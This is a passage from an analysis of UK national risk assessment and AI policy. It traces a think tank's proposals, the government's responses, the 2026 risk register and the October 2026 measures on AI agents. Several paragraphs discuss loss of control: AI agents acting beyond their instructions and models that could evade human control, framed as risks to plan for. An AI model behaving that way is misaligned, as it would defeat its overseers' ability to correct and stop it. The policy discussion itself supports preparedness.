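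CLTR's first complaint was that the roles of owning risks, overseeing them and checking the results were still not separate enough. It thought the Head of Resilience could become something like a Chief Risk Officer, but only if the post had real powers and reported to both the chair of the ministerial committee on resilience, ideally the Prime Minister, and the chair of an independent resilience institute. The second reporting line would weaken the separation CLTR wanted, because the institute would be supervising an official whose work it was meant to scrutinise.

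CLTR suggested modelling the institute on the Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created by law in 2008 to advise ministers and monitor their progress. The Climate Change Committee is a good precedent for independence, but it also shows that an independent body can expose failures and still depend on ministers to fix them. The House of Lords committee noted that the climate body itself found in 2021 that efforts to adapt to climate change had not kept pace with the risk.

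CLTR was also dissatisfied that the government had not explained its promises on vulnerability. It wanted officials to assess vulnerability alongside likelihood and impact, then give each gap an owner and a deadline. It also asked where the money would come from. These are probably its most practical criticisms, since the country can know a great deal about a risk and still have no one responsible for reducing it.

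CLTR now asked for a specific time horizon, 15 to 25 years, for chronic catastrophic and existential risks, and suggested that these risks might need their own register. A separate register would answer the government's objection that long forecasts are too uncertain to put on the same matrix as floods and train crashes. But it could go unused in planning unless departments had to act on it.

CLTR asked for AI, climate change and biosecurity to "feature more prominently", as the Cabinet Office had "originally called for". The claim about the Cabinet Office overstates what Mordaunt said about AI, but the complaint was fair. ChatGPT had come out three weeks earlier, and ministers had just published an eight-year resilience plan that contained almost nothing on AI.

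CLTR's last two points were broader. It wanted the country to adapt after a crisis as well as recover, which would require officials to update the register regularly and look for risks that make each other worse. It also proposed a new international forum on extreme risks. CLTR gave few details of how either would work, and the government had already agreed to update the NSRA continuously.

### Evidence of CLTR's influence

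Ministers credited others for the changes and did not name CLTR or Ord. In the Framework, they said they had reviewed the NSRA with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Cabinet Office had commissioned a review from the Academy, which the UK Government described in a reply as "semi-independent", and several hundred people contributed to the wider exercise. In the same reply, ministers credited the Academy and the Lords committee for the government's promise to reconsider vulnerability, and the methodology review for the longer horizon and multiple scenarios.

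Ministers were careful about crediting even the Lords committee. They said their own reviews and other reports, including one by the National Audit Office on Covid-19, had already identified many of the improvements it proposed. This is plausible, since the review of the NSRA began months before the committee reported, although governments have an obvious reason to say it.

In 2022 a member of the Lords asked whether the strategy would include recommendations from *Managing Extreme Risks*, a report by the Institute for Government, another think tank. The government replied (on Parallel Parliament) that it had drawn on outside reports from a range of organisations, including parliamentary committees and formal advisory bodies. It didn't name CLTR, which may have been among them. The question also shows that CLTR had competition from at least one larger think tank pressing the government on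 the same subject.

In its response to the Framework, CLTR did not claim credit for any of the changes. It would have had trouble proving such a claim, because Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, and Vallance had also criticised the short horizon, and the Lords committee had recommended the same five-year horizon that ministers chose. The proposals more distinctive to CLTR and Ord were the three lines of defence, the separate audit institute and the departmental unit for AI. Ministers adopted none of these, though they would probably have adopted at least one if CLTR had been the main influence on the Framework.

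The lack of official credit is only weak evidence against CLTR's influence, because CLTR does much of its work by helping officials privately. According to the joint paper, the three lines of defence had reached people inside government by early 2022. Ord's evidence may also have encouraged the Lords committee to recommend a Chief Risk Officer. Most likely, CLTR added to an existing consensus for a better NSRA, and its own governance proposals reached officials but did not persuade ministers.

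### Oversight since 2022

Ministers had given the Covid-19 Inquiry as one reason to wait before deciding on a Chief Risk Officer or an independent office. In July 2024 the Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to advise governments across the UK on preparing for emergencies and to assess how ready they were. This was close to what CLTR and the Lords committee had wanted, and a public inquiry has far more authority than a think tank. The government replied in January 2025, accepting the need for outside challenge but not committing to create the body. Outside experts now question departments' scores in the NSRA, but they are no substitute for the body because they don't audit the plans for dealing with each risk.

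In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged its resilience work into a COBR Directorate, which also handles crises. This may help planners learn from the people who respond to emergencies. But ministers had separated the two jobs only three years earlier so that some officials could concentrate on prevention and preparation. Urgent work could now more easily take staff away from long-term risks, which is the problem Ord wanted an independent Chief Risk Officer to solve.

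## How UK risk documents have treated AI since 2023

AI was almost absent from the 2022 Framework but got more attention in the UK Government's 2023 *National Risk Register*. In its foreword, ministers named AI among the technologies "transforming our world" and acknowledged that it brought risks as well as opportunities. CLTR had asked for this in December 2022, but the release of ChatGPT probably did more than any think tank to get ministers' attention.

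Officials classed AI as a chronic risk in 2023 and in the 2025 register, so they gave it neither a score nor a reasonable worst-case scenario. They published a fuller assessment in July 2025.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote the *Chronic risks analysis* together. They thought the usual estimates of probability and impact worked less well for lasting problems that affect many parts of society, so they instead reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks could affect one another.

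In the chapter on AI, the UK government focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It attributes recent progress to better machine learning, larger datasets and more computing power. It reports that the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months, which would mean at least eightfold growth each year. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029, so the chapter will probably be badly out of date by then.

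Most of the harms in the chapter are familiar, such as biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and lost jobs. In the short term, officials think AI could reduce trust in government and help less skilled attackers. For the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs it will displace, and they warn that an arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. The gravest danger, that frontier AI may help someone design bioweapons, appears only in a short note on a diagram of links to other risks.

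The chapter does not mention loss of control. Its closest remark is that progress may outpace safety measures. The omission is odd because one of the chapter's main examples of mitigation is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. By March 2026 the institute was studying whether these models could evade human control.

The analysis looks much further ahead than the register. In their guidance for organisations, officials suggest combining several chronic risks into a scenario, then working out the consequences from one year ahead to "20 years and beyond". In their example, which combines AI with cyber threats and skills shortages, attacks with AI-designed ransomware increase and firms can't hire enough specialists to defend themselves.

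This is close to the 15 to 25 years that CLTR wanted for chronic catastrophic risks. But the exercise is voluntary, the example is mild, and the mitigations in the analysis "may not represent current government policy", so nobody could use it to check whether a department was doing its job.

### New entries in the 2026 register

The government added seven risks to the register in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). That announcement and the official guide name eight between them, so officials may have counted two as one. None of the eight is for AI itself. Three are cyber attacks, on data infrastructure, water and police systems. The other five are interference in democratic processes, disruption to data infrastructure, "digital resilience failure", disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage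 to the gas network.

AI does affect several of these risks. The UK government notes in the guide that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and easier to launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (2026) gives the same scores for all three new cyber attacks: a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. In the water scenario, malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery takes months.

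Planning for these attacks would help in some AI emergencies. A water company that has practised running its pumps without computers will cope better whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent. But readers can't tell how much AI contributes to the 5–25%, or how quickly that contribution is growing. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period over which officials score malicious risks. The warning doesn't contradict the scores, since an AI-powered attack could do far less damage than the scenarios describe.

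Several of the new entries followed real events. Officials based the digital resilience failure entry on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a software failure that disrupted services around the world, and the entry appeared two years later. They added the water attack after reports of similar attacks on the sector. In 2021, Hilton and Baylon had criticised this reliance on recent events. It could mean that nobody publishes an AI scenario until after the first serious AI incident.

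If the government added an AI entry, it could still remove it later. In the same edition, officials removed the entry on disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies less on them.

### Arguments for and against a separate AI register

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the question about loss of control that Jarvis answered in February 2026. Jarvis said the science department's AI Risk Register covered the full range of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not say who could read it, how officials scored the risks or whether anyone had to plan for its scenarios. The government does not appear to have published the register.

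There are good reasons to handle AI separately. AI can make many other risks worse, and no single scenario could represent them all. Specialists can revise a separate register quickly as models improve, and they can describe weaknesses more openly if attackers can't read it. The country also doesn't need a different plan for every cause of an emergency, since hospitals need backup power in a blackout whether a storm or an AI system caused it.

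The main drawback is that the people who would have to respond may never see the scenarios. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers that draw up lists of local risks. Without a loss-of-control scenario in the NSRA or the public register, the forums have little reason to consider how they would manage if they had to switch off AI systems they had come to rely on. The science department could share its scenarios privately, but Jarvis did not say that it does.

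Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can read the old public registers and see what the government got wrong about pandemics, but outsiders can't check an AI scenario they have never seen. The House of Lords committee devoted part of its 2021 report to "a culture of secrecy" in central government. Officials already publish general descriptions of some attacks and other sensitive subjects while keeping the details classified, and they could do the same for AI.

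It is also unclear who would coordinate the response. In February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the science department, answered another parliamentary question, about what mechanisms existed across government to prepare for loss of control. He pointed to the AI Security Institute's research and to a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow people's goals. He did not name a committee, a plan or a responsible official. Such research might prevent an emergency, but it does not set out how departments should respond to one.

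In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues argue for comprehensive emergency response protocols. They warn that failures of advanced AI could widely disrupt essential services and worsen existing weaknesses. That is a reason to involve general emergency planners as well as AI specialists.

### Could officials score loss of control?

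One defence of keeping loss of control out of the NSRA is that nobody can sensibly quantify it. When asked in a further question whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan said that the AI Security Institute's role included making risk evaluation more rigorous, but he did not say whether the existing models were adequate.

Uncertainty has not kept other risks off the matrix. The 2026 edition includes a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, though there is very little data on how often that happens. For digital resilience failure, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Each range covers three of the five bands on its scale. Officials could publish an equally wide range for AI and give it a low confidence rating.

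Choosing a method would be harder, because there are too few cases of serious loss of control for officials to model it as they do accidents. The method for attacks, which weighs intent, capability and vulnerability, may suit it better, even though an AI agent acting outside its instructions has no human attacker behind it. The AI Security Institute studies whether models have abilities that could help them evade control, and how inclined they are to act against their developers' wishes. These correspond roughly to capability and intent, and officials could combine them with an assessment of how well the relevant systems are protected. The result would depend heavily on judgement, as scores for terrorism do.

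The choice of scenario would probably matter more than the score. The country could recover from an AI agent that disabled one company's computers, but it might not recover from one that spread widely and resisted attempts to stop it. If officials wrote only the milder scenario, they could repeat the mistake they made with coronaviruses, when the only separate entry was for a small outbreak. They would need at least two scenarios, which the NSRA's methodology now allows.

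### CLTR's later work on AI

Since 2022, CLTR has made more specific proposals on AI. In August 2023 it published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers, with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Turing centre exists to inform UK security policy. CLTR's main partners on "Future Proof" had been academic centres that study existential risk, so this partnership gave it a more conventional route to security officials.

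In 2024 CLTR proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, meaning cases in which people misuse AI or it malfunctions. According to Government Technology's *Government needs AI incident reporting system, says think tank*, CLTR warned that without one the science department would miss failures in highly capable models, including bias and "misaligned agents", and harm from the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits.

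Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the paper for CLTR, suggested that the system could be part of the department's central function for AI regulation. It would start with the most urgent gap and might eventually collect reports from every UK regulator. Starting small makes sense, because collecting reports of every minor fault could make the few important ones hard to find.

Incident reports would also help with risk assessment. Officials have little data on AI failures, and a record of small ones would give them a basis for likelihood scores before a large one happens. Aviation authorities use near-miss reports in much the same way.

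In September 2025 CLTR published a report on how prepared the UK was for security incidents involving AI. The lawyer Tom Whittaker writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that CLTR expected serious incidents to become more likely as AI improved and spread, whether someone abused it or it disrupted essential infrastructure. CLTR had not asked for an AI emergency plan in 2021.

### The measures of October 2026

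The government moved closer to CLTR's position on 12 October 2026, when Narayan, by then Minister for AI, made a Cabinet Office statement to Parliament. He said that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own and that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which they went beyond their instructions (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

| Subject | CLTR's earlier work | Government position in October 2026 |
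|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A central system for reports of AI misuse and malfunctions | Considering how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses |
| AI agents | A warning that officials would miss incidents involving misaligned agents | Developing plans for when agents cause serious harm |
| Emergency preparedness | A report on readiness for AI security incidents | Taking "first steps" towards a specialist response capability |
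| Government's own use of AI | Reporting of harm to the public, such as wrongly stopped benefits | No specific measure |

The government comes closest to what CLTR asked for on incident reporting, but its version may be narrower. Ministers are considering incident reporting as part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. If they limit reporting to those services, it could miss a dangerous failure inside an AI company, or a faulty benefits decision that involved no security breach. CLTR wanted the system to cover both.

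The plan for AI agents goes further than anything in the 2026 register. The Cabinet Office said a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise. This weakens the case for relying on general preparations. Backup generators will help a hospital through a power cut, but they won't help officials identify or stop the agents responsible.

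Most of the measures were still at an early stage. Narayan promised to develop the response plans over the following "weeks and months", and said the government would consult parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services on the proposals for the Bill.

Work on cyber defence was further along. In two pilots, officials had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension. He also said the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The government had been negotiating with AI companies and the United States to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The institute's evidence on loss of control therefore depends partly on decisions made outside the UK.

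Narayan did not mention CLTR. He explained that AI agents had become more capable and that companies and public bodies were using them with less human oversight, which would be reason enough to act without any lobbying. RAND's researchers had also called for emergency protocols. CLTR raised incident reporting two years before the government announced its plans, so it may have made the government more receptive to the idea, but the public record shows only that the two agreed, not that CLTR influenced the decision.

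Lord Vallance now chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which leads the wider programme on AI. He criticised the two-year horizon when he was chief scientific adviser.

Narayan did not promise an AI scenario in the NSRA or the public register, and he did not say whether the new response plans would use the scenarios in the AI Risk Register. He named the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport as partners in the planning. He did not name the science department, which held the AI Risk Register in February.
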